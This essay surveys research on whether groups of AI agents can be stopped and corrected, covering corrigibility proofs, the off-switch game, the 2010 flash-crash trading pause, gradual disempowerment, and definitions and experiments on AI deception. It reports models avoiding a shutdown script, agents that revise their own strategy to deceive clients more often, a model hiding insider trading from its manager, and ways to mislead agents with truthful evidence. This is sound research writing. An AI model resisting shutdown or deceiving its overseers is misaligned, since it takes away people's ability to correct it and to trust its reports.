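Some harms may develop faster than rival companies can negotiate a contract. Even if people cannot agree on how their AI agents should behave, they might still be able to stop the agents. Researchers have mostly studied whether a single AI system would let the people who built it stop it. When harm comes from many agents, it may matter more whether anyone has both the power and a reason to stop them all.

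### Requirements for a single system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with whatever its creators consider a correction. They did not expect this to happen by default, because an agent pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or give it a different goal. A corrigible system must meet at least four requirements:

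1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new agents.

An agent rewarded for shutting down on command can still have an incentive to manipulate whether the command is given. Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10, and there is an even chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can trick them into pressing the button or leaving it alone, but doing either reduces its payoff by 1. If the reward for shutting down is 2, not interfering is worth 6 on average, while preventing the press is worth 9. If the reward is 20, not interfering is worth 15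 on average, while causing the press is worth 19. Only a reward between 8 and 12 removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that rewards set too low or too high create such incentives, and they found no shutdown button design that met all their criteria.

They also doubted that penalties for deception would work. A penalised agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, and might look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They wanted a system that never had that incentive.

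### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes giving the agent a reason to keep its switch working. The agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. On average, acting at once is worth −1, while deferring to a human who knows the true value is worth 2, because the human allows the action when it is worth 4 and presses the switch when it is worth −6.

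More generally, the agent's incentive to defer is

*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the value of the action to the human, *π*(*U*) is the chance that the human allows it, and E stands for the average over what the agent believes. If the human always chooses correctly, *Δ* is never negative. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

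The human has to be fairly reliable, though. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring in the example is worth 2 − 5*e*, so it is better than switching off only if *e* is below 40%. Confidence also weakens the incentive to defer. An agent that is 95% sure the action is worth 4 can expect 3.5 from acting at once, but only 3.39 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that an agent has less reason to defer when it is very sure what an irrational human wants. Less deference is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

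Researchers disagree about how much real systems resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In another team's tests, three models stopped resisting entirely once their instructions explained how to comply.

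Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The three models that resisted date from 2025, and the experiment covered a single task with no serious consequences. But the experiment suggests that clear instructions can remove much of the resistance, at least in ordinary work.

### Proofs about more than one agent

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent either picks one of two actions or asks a human to pick for it. The paper calls the game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

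In one version, each agent has a best action that does not depend on what the other does, but neither agent is sure which action that is. Both agents ask the human under some combinations of uncertainty about the action and confidence in the human, and they are more inclined to ask when the human is more rational. If the agents suspect that the best action depends on the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors, then under some beliefs an agent becomes less inclined to ask as the human becomes more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues found other beliefs under which both agents still ask, so a designer could try to give agents those beliefs.

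They also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary. They proved that uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender consult a fully rational human who shares its goal. The defender never strictly prefers to consult a human who answers at random. All these results assume a single human who follows a fixed rule, so they don't cover several owners who want different things.

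*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers an agent that can copy itself. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step within a fixed number of rounds. The limit holds even if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, and it falls as the agent's errors shrink.

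The proof assumes that every copy inherits the objectives unchanged. If attackers could rewrite a copy, no general procedure could determine whether the altered agent would ever misbehave, although people could still check its behaviour over a limited period.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control, using a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). The guarantee against this gradual loss is much weaker than the one against sudden disobedience. If the agent commits none of the violations above, the chance that the meter passes a level *λ* within *T* rounds is at most exp(−*λ*²/2*T*). For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, this upper bound is 96%, and it approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows.

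### Ten switches that nobody presses

Suppose every agent in the ten-firm example has a switch that restores the human checks, and always obeys it. When all ten agents run unchecked, if only one owner presses the switch, that owner's payoff falls from −7 to −9, so nobody presses it. Making the agents more deferential would not help, because each would ask its owner what to do, and each well-informed owner would correctly answer that letting it run unchecked leaves the owner better off by 2.

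Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that, at the extreme, one of their two players could represent the whole human race and the other all AI systems. A single person with one switch for all ten agents would press it, because that would raise the owners' combined result from −70 to 0. But the owners cannot act as one person, so the game's lesson does not apply to them.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility neither guarantees a benefit to the human nor is necessary for one. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The first is that the human switches the agent off whenever that is better than letting it run, as every owner in the example would. The second is that switching off is worth at least 0 on average. This fails for an owner who acts alone, for whom switching off is worth −9. Switching off a single agent is a safe fallback only if its surroundings are safe, and here that depends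 on what the other nine agents do.

### What it takes to correct a system

The owner of a single agent can usually see what it is doing, has authority over it, and can stop it at a bearable cost. Ten rival owners may lack all of these advantages with respect to the group. Correcting a whole system requires:

1. someone who can see what the system is doing, soon enough to act
2. authority over enough of its parts
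3. a stop that other agents do not fill in for
4. a cost of stopping that people can tolerate

Each owner in the ten-firm example sees one agent and a marketplace full of unverified offers. Someone would need records from many firms to trace the clutter to its source, and rivals have reason to keep those records from one another. The marketplace operator or a regulator might be able to collect them.

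A regulator can be useful without having authority over every firm. If it can restore the checks at seven of the ten firms, the owners' combined loss falls from 70 to 21. But the owners of those seven firms get −3 each, while the owners of the other three get 0. Firms would therefore have a reason to move out of the regulator's reach, and the regulator might gradually lose its authority.

This calculation assumes that the three remaining firms do not expand. If they took over all of the other seven's unchecked work, the total damage would stay the same even though seven switches had worked. An effective stop would then have to cover every firm that could take over the work, or restrict something they all need, such as access to the marketplace.

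Stopping the agents may also interrupt useful work. If each owner loses *c* from a full stop, each ends at −*c* instead of −7, so stopping is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 7. This loss is likely to grow as people come to depend on the agents, as they do on the automated companies in the production web.

### A five-second pause

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a brief halt in trading seems to have ended a harmful process without correcting any individual trader. MacKenzie, in *The Five-Second Pause*, describes how the prices of US shares and the futures contracts that track them fell about 5% in around five minutes, with no news to explain it. An investment firm had set a simple program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts, then began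 selling to one another to avoid holding too many. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading also raised the volume, so the original program sold faster.

Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. This triggered an automatic safeguard, which paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the prices of futures and then shares began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

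The pause did not fix anyone's program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concludes that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Another version of the paper, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

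The exchange was able to stop the fall because it met all four conditions. It could see every order for the contract and halt them all at once. The contract traded only on the exchange's platform, so trading could not continue elsewhere, and a five-second pause did traders very little harm.

The stock market had no such common stop that afternoon. Many trading programs switched themselves off because prices were moving so sharply, and people at other firms pressed the stop buttons on their screens. The firms had good reason to stop, since strange prices could mean that a disaster had occurred or that their data was faulty. Each system stopped when its owner wanted it to, but together the firms withdrew so many orders that the market became worse for everyone and some shares had almost no market. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40.50 to one cent.

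Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading together. Under rules described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a 10% move in a share's price within five minutes would halt trading in that share for five minutes across all US markets. A halt on only one exchange would have left traders free to keep trading on the others.

One episode cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, and CME Group was judging its own safeguard. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, its members warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. The crash also may not have been a diffuse harm, because it might not have happened without the first large seller. But that seller's order cannot fully explain the crash, because the market had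 absorbed two sales of at least the same size during the previous year.

The pause worked partly because some people thought prices had fallen too far and were ready to buy. Pausing the agents in the ten-firm example would achieve much less, because the owners would face the same incentives when the agents restarted. A brief halt can interrupt a spiral driven by fast reactions, but ending a harmful equilibrium requires a lasting change to the incentives, such as a charge or a binding contract.

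### Slack and control

Research on industrial accidents helps explain why such a short pause could be effective. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving people little time to intervene. The futures market was tightly coupled, and the pause added five seconds to that time.

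Perrow also pointed out that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex pose a dilemma. They need central control because there is no time for consultation, but they also need decisions made by people close to the problem because nobody at the centre can foresee every interaction. The exchange largely avoided this dilemma because its safeguard only had to detect a dangerous price movement, leaving traders to work out what the contracts were worth. A regulator who had to redesign the behaviour of thousands of AI agents during a crisis would face the dilemma in full.

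Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, treats safety as a control problem in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that accidents happen when nobody keeps a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as designed. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, an accurate model of how the system behaves, and feedback about its current state. Leveson counts managers, regulators and legislatures as controllers, along with machines and their operators.

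Her account supports the need for both authority and a view of the whole, and adds that a controller with a mistaken model can misuse a working switch. During the flash crash, for example, some traders stopped their systems because they feared a catastrophe that had not occurred. A factory already has managers who can control it, but a market of rival firms may have no one who can. People would first have to create such an authority, against the interests of any firm that profits from the harm.

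### Losing the means of correction

A five-second pause is cheap, but shutting down the systems on which a society depends would not be. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently serve human preferences fairly well, but this is not automatic.
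2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
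5. Failures in one system can worsen failures in another, as when companies use their wealth to influence regulation.
6. If the failures grow together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps eventually to keep themselves alive.

The need for human labour has acted as a standing means of correction. Employers have to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour had received around 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending made up around 70%. They acknowledge that societies have committed terrible crimes while depending on people, but argue that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, and that this limit might disappear if AI replaced human workers.

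A strike shows how this kind of correction works. Workers see much of what their organisation does and control their own labour, and a strike is effective when nobody else can do their jobs. If AI agents can do those jobs, a strike stops very little. People might not notice for a long time that workers have lost this leverage, because workers would still have the right to strike.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable.

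### Whether people would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that everyone would lose control. Some people would still own capital and earn income from it, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. Owners and political leaders could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. Only a few of them would need to cooperate to prevent it, as Carl Shulman argued about governments. The response estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

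This is a strong argument that some people would keep control, but it gives everyone else little reassurance, because a small group of owners might be able to stop a harmful process but have no reason to. They would be like the firms in the version of the ten-firm example where all the damage falls on the public.

Another argument in the response is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That depends on how long a remedy remains affordable. Suppose a full stop in the first year would cost each owner in the ten-firm example 1, and the cost of stopping rose by 1 with each year of delay. Stopping would be worthwhile only in the first six years, so owners who took eight years to agree that the harm was serious would be too late.

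Even with honest advisers available, too many people might also choose not to hear the warnings. The response itself describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, in which many customers prefer AI systems that play down the risks. These customers treat warnings from people with more truthful systems as attacks on their status.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by Jan Kulveit, argues that giving everyone a personal AI representative would help people defend their interests but would not be enough. Companies and states would have representatives too, and could pay for more capable ones. Today, a person suing a large company faces other humans and has some chance of outwitting them. Someone with a cheap AI model would have less chance against a company using a much stronger one. A company's agents could also share information and plans easily,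 while millions of personal agents would serve people with different aims.

The ten-firm example supports this conclusion even without differences in capability. Each owner has a perfectly loyal representative, and all ten still end up worse off. The post therefore also calls for institutions, in particular something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter suggested that the government could assign every citizen an equally capable representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules, as in a giant parliament. This would reduce the inequality and help with coordination, but it would require a government that still answered to its citizens.

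Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and collective action that might change a society's course. People respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore produce new coalitions and demands for regulation before the technology displaces most workers. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation that AI is approaching a technological threshold.

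Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, but they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that resistance depends on. Jedlička is still right that resistance could change the outcome. Its timing may be decisive, because people who can still halt production by refusing to work have more power than people who live on payments from the state.

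### Which requirements carry over

Soares and colleagues wrote their requirements for a system that might have reasons to resist its programmers. A market has no such reasons, so it can neither tolerate nor resist being stopped. Whether people can stop it depends on the four conditions for correcting a system. Individual agents still need to obey, because a command to stop them all is useless if they ignore it. But obeying their owners is not enough, because an exchange or regulator could halt them only if designers made them accept some commands their owners oppose. That would give great power to whoever issued those commands.

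The requirement not to manipulate or deceive also applies to each agent, but it has no direct equivalent for a group without aims, because manipulation requires an intent to mislead. A market's overseers may still hold false beliefs about it, but those beliefs need a different explanation.

The requirement to repair safety measures makes sense for a group, but someone has to make the repair. Suppose repairing a faulty trading halt costs 5 and is worth 2 to each of ten owners. The repair is worth 20 in total, but an owner who paid for it alone would lose 3. An agent could at least report the fault, if someone were responsible for receiving such reports and acting on them.

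The requirement to preserve people's ability to make corrections carries over to groups most directly, because people can check whether they still have that ability without attributing a motive to the group. For a single agent, the requirement covers only the agent's own actions. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, extends it to the larger system when an agent modifies itself, builds other agents or passes some of its thinking to external systems, but no agent in the ten-firm example does any of these things. Every agent in a society could keep its own off switch working while people lost the skills, income and bargaining power they needed to use those switches. Institutions would have to prevent this. They could test common halts regularly and keep enough trained people to run essential services while the agents were off.

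## Deception: false beliefs that no agent set out to cause

People will halt a group of AI agents only if they know that something is wrong. Research on deception is mostly about detecting an AI system that hides its faults from its overseers. But a regulator or the public can also form false beliefs about a group of agents when no agent meant to mislead anyone. Whether that counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intent.

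### Two definitions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that in philosophy, deceiving usually means intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Under this definition, someone who misleads by accident does not deceive. Deceiving does not require lying, since an athlete can deceive an opponent with a feint and a speaker can do so by leaving something out.

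In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this idea into a test for AI systems. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The sender does not believe the claim.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour, so an examiner can apply the definitions without settling whether a machine has a mind. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour to cause that outcome, so it would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were certain anyway.

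*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the test with a war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten, and only the army knows whether it is. It gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, so it attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it pretends to be strong by defending. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. It defends only to influence the enemy's decision, so it intends that decision and deceives the enemy about its strength.

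The functional definition comes from the study of animal signals. A hoverfly's stripes make birds mistake it for a wasp, which protects the hoverfly even though it does not intend to fool them. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses this kind of definition because researchers do not know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

*AI Deception*, a November 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender, or could do so, and is reasonable given what the receiver believes. The receiver's belief must also differ from the sender's, so the definition is not purely functional. It requires the sender to have a belief, and a hoverfly presumably has none about whether it is a wasp. A purely functional definition would require only that the signal mislead the receiver and benefit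 the sender.

The intentional definition therefore requires the sender to have an aim, while the functional definition requires only that the sender benefit. Neither requires the sender to know the truth. For example, a salesperson who makes up a detail to win a sale, without knowing or caring whether it is true, can meet all three of Ward's conditions.

### Selection

Misleading messages can spread because they get better results than accurate ones. Suppose many merchants have AI agents that write product descriptions, and 2% of the descriptions exaggerate by mistake. Exaggerated descriptions sell 50% more than accurate ones, and each month the agents copy descriptions in proportion to their sales. The ratio of exaggerated to accurate descriptions grows by half every month. After 10 months, 54% of descriptions exaggerate, and after 15 months, 90% do. Withdrawing one merchant's agent would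 change little, because the others would keep copying exaggerated descriptions.

On the intentional definition, whether the agents deceive depends on what they would do if they learned the truth. An agent believes its description if it would delete an exaggeration after discovering it, so it does not deceive. If an agent would keep the exaggeration because it sells, then by Ward's test it does not believe the description, and it deceives if it is trying to make customers buy. Both kinds of agent produce the same descriptions until someone tells them the facts. On a purely functional definition, both deceive from the start, since both profit from the customers' mistake. On the survey's definition, the agent that believes the description does not deceive, because its customers believe the same thing.

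Selection can also happen inside a single model during training, when a developer reinforces whatever outputs score best. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls misleading outputs "behavioral deception" when they come from training or from statistical patterns in the data rather than from pursuing a goal that deception would serve.

### Assembly

True reports can also lead people to a false belief if each leaves out something different. Suppose ten firms each handle one stage of every order in an online marketplace, such as packing, payment or delivery. Each firm's agent accurately reports that 95% of orders passed through its stage without a fault. Customers who see all ten reports conclude that about 95% of orders arrive as they should. But if faults at the different stages are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of orders pass through all ten stages without a fault.

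Each agent reports only on its own stage and leaves out the other nine, which its owner never asked about. If one agent stopped publishing, customers would still have nine reports of 95% and would make the same mistake. Any lost money or missing parcels could therefore be a diffuse harm.

Under the intentional definition, no agent here is a deceiver as long as the agents write the reports for their owners. Each agent would publish the same figure even if customers were going to order anyway, so it does not intend to affect their decision. The functional definition is harder to apply because it concerns a signal from one sender. All ten firms profit from the extra orders, but no single report produces the false belief.

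*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies deliberate assembly, in which coordinated producers select, divide and order true posts so that a language model acting as an analyst will accept a conclusion the posts do not establish. The paper shows how to exploit this weakness, but it does not measure how often honest, uncoordinated reports mislead people.

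Experiments can test whether a group reaches false beliefs when no agent lies. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), the agents in a group have some facts in common, and each also knows facts that the others don't. No agent can find the right answer from its own facts, but a single agent with all the facts can. If the group still gets the answer wrong after talking, it may have failed to share or combine what its members knew, even though everything they said was true.

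### Gamed measures

An indicator can also improve while what it is supposed to measure gets worse. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes in a year and victims report 600 of them. The police then assign an AI agent to cut the cost of their telephone line, and it makes calls shorter and waiting times longer. The next year there are 1,100 crimes, but victims report only 500. Every published figure is correct, but reported crime has fallen by 17% while actual crime has risen by 10%.

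If the police believe that crime is falling, neither the intentional definition nor the survey's applies. A purely functional definition might apply because the police get credit for the apparent improvement. But it would class them as deceivers even though they are as mistaken as everyone else.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how this could happen across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not for helping Bob decide whether Alice would contribute to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects progress on easily measured goals to increasingly outpace progress on other goals. Companies would pursue profit instead of value to customers, and police would pursue fewer complaints instead of less crime. At first people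 would notice the problems and improve the measures. Eventually that work would become too complex for human reasoning, and people would hand it to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own.

Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the changes would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. But capable AI could also help people reason and design better measures, so the outcome depends partly on whether that help keeps up with these problems.

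Christiano's story does eventually include deceivers. The police hide their failures and manipulate citizens, and advisers persuade investors that they have affected the world when they have not. Christiano presents these as problems that arise if people fail to solve intent alignment, so the story is not evidence that aligned systems would mislead the public. The simpler example of the telephone line does not depend on such a failure. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that agents may exploit weak measures deliberately or unintentionally, and that both can harm the whole marketplace.

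### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less truthful. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

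GPT-4o mini simulated the audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person compared two messages, wrote some thoughts, and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. One method trained the model to reproduce the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded them. The other also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

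El and Zou measured falsehood by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while a trained model's pitch described soft silicone, which was not in the product description. In another example, a trained model raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. People who checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements mostly agreed with them, although GPT-4o missed some cases of encouraging unsafe behaviour.

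El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains in these figures are percentage points above 50%, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model's pitch won about 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The increases in falsehood are relative, and the starting rates were often low. The sales pair combines results from different training methods, and the elections pair combines results from different models. The table shows matched results for the method that included the audience's thoughts.

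| Setting and model | Contests won by the trained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, but the 14.0% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three more per thousand. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more truthful, so greater success with an audience does not always come with more falsehood.

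The simulated audience is a further limitation. Its members saw the two messages but not the source, so they could not catch invented details. Real customers can return a product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. When El and Zou described the audience by demographic facts such as age and income instead of personality, training still made messages more popular. In that test, on average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0%, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

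El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but it does not show that training on real people's choices would produce the same falsehoods. El and Zou point out that AI agents may do more of the buying in future, which would make a simulated audience more realistic.

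It is unclear whether the trained models are deceivers, because the experiment measures only whether a pitch mismatches its source. A model could produce a mismatch because it was trying to influence the customer, or because it had learned that pitches with concrete details do well. Ward's test would check whether the model would write a different pitch if the sale were certain. The experiment is a good example of selection, since no one asked for falsehoods. But it trained one model at a time, so it did not show rival firms in a market driving each other towards falsehood.

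### Agents that revise their own strategy

Deceivers are easier to find in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone, and an auditor, also GPT-4o, compared those statements with the profiles. After bidding, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once, with no guidance about honesty. The table shows the results for agents that had not been told they could deceive.

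| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more contracts and deceived more often, although their abilities stayed the same. The agents had already made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising anything, so competition did not create the deception. The extra deception may not have caused all the extra wins, because agents might also have learned to present themselves better. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still found more than five deceptive claims per session,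 so this did not test honest bidding.

The agents' reflections show that much of the deception was deliberate. Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%. Without guidance towards deception, the agents also recognised all of their own deceptive statements that the auditor had found. These agents count as individual deceivers under either definition. The experiment provides little evidence about selection across a population because, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes, each agent revised itself. The client also had no way to check the claims or punish a bidder that later failed to deliver.

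### Declarations that do not match actions

The evidence of intent is weaker in a game about sharing a natural resource. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents based on GPT-5 mini build industry and armies for up to 40 turns. This activity depleted a shared biosphere, and everyone would lose if it ran out. Agents could attack their neighbours, and each turn they declared whom, if anyone, they would attack next.

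Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. The share of declarations that did not match the next action was 44% when agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most mismatches were threats that an agent did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases.

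Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent might have meant what it declared and changed its mind when a neighbour grew stronger. The 44% therefore measures unreliable declarations, some of which may have been deceptive. Permission to lie raised the rate by 21 points, which suggests that agents deliberately misled one another when they thought the rules allowed it. Researchers could separate lies from changes of mind by asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes its declaration.

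The one definite deception in the game came from the experimenters, who told the agents that green energy would help restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage. The agents' own false declarations did not clearly make the group worse off. Where agents had permission to lie, more of them survived and more of the biosphere remained, so a count of lies is a poor measure of collective harm.

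### Tests that every agent can pass

Sahbane and colleagues built an automatic check from Ward's definition. For every possible state of a game, a program works out what the sender intends and what both sides believe, and flags the sender if the definition's three conditions are all met. During training, the program accepts only new strategies that pass this check. In two small games, this prevented deception while letting the sender do as well as an honest player could. Checking every state may be impractical outside such games.

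The check would pass all ten agents in the marketplace example, because none of them intends the customers' decision. Reading the agents' reasoning would miss the problem too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model that traded shares on an insider tip, then reasoned that it should hide this from its manager, but the marketplace agents have nothing similar to hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs. A test for that mismatch would also pass the agents, because each one reports exactly the figure it has.

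An examiner could instead test what the audience believes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* distinguishes whether each statement is true, what the statements together support, and what the reader believes. In the marketplace, all ten reports are true and together support a figure of about 60%, but customers believe the figure is 95%. The examiner could then remove each report in turn and find that the false belief remains, which would show that no single agent is responsible for it.

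Deception that arises through selection leaves different evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether a misleading signal recurs, becomes more common as its rewards increase, and changes what receivers do. A regulator could test for all three without knowing what any agent intends. For a gamed measure, the remedy is a second, independent measure. For example, the city could ask a random sample of residents whether they had been victims of crime, which would reveal the rise in crime missing from the reports.

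Inspecting the agents can also fail because the deceiver has left. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents with private memories and a shared, searchable web encountered fabricated claims drawn from a set of 540. They accepted the claims up to 96.0% of the time, and false beliefs could persist after the deceiver stopped taking part. Someone inspecting the agents then might find only agents repeating what they believed. Corrections reduced false belief from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it.

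### What individual honesty can prevent

Honest agents would still prevent much harm, because they would not lie about their abilities in order to win a contract or knowingly make up what a product is made of. Even one dishonest agent can do disproportionate damage. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), an agent gave false testimony to a group that had to piece together the facts. Of the members that had only true evidence after the first round, 83% had also picked up the false evidence by the second, while only 38% of those that began with false evidence picked up the true evidence.

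Honesty alone does not stop selection, because agents can sincerely copy a mistake. Checking claims can stop it. In the product description example, exaggerations die out if the agents find and remove more than a third of them each month, because that outweighs the 50% advantage in sales. A marketplace could also remove the advantage. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) observes that earlier work on honest marketplace agents either diagnosed the problem or altered the model, but left the platform's incentives unchanged. It proposes penalties to an agent's reputation instead.

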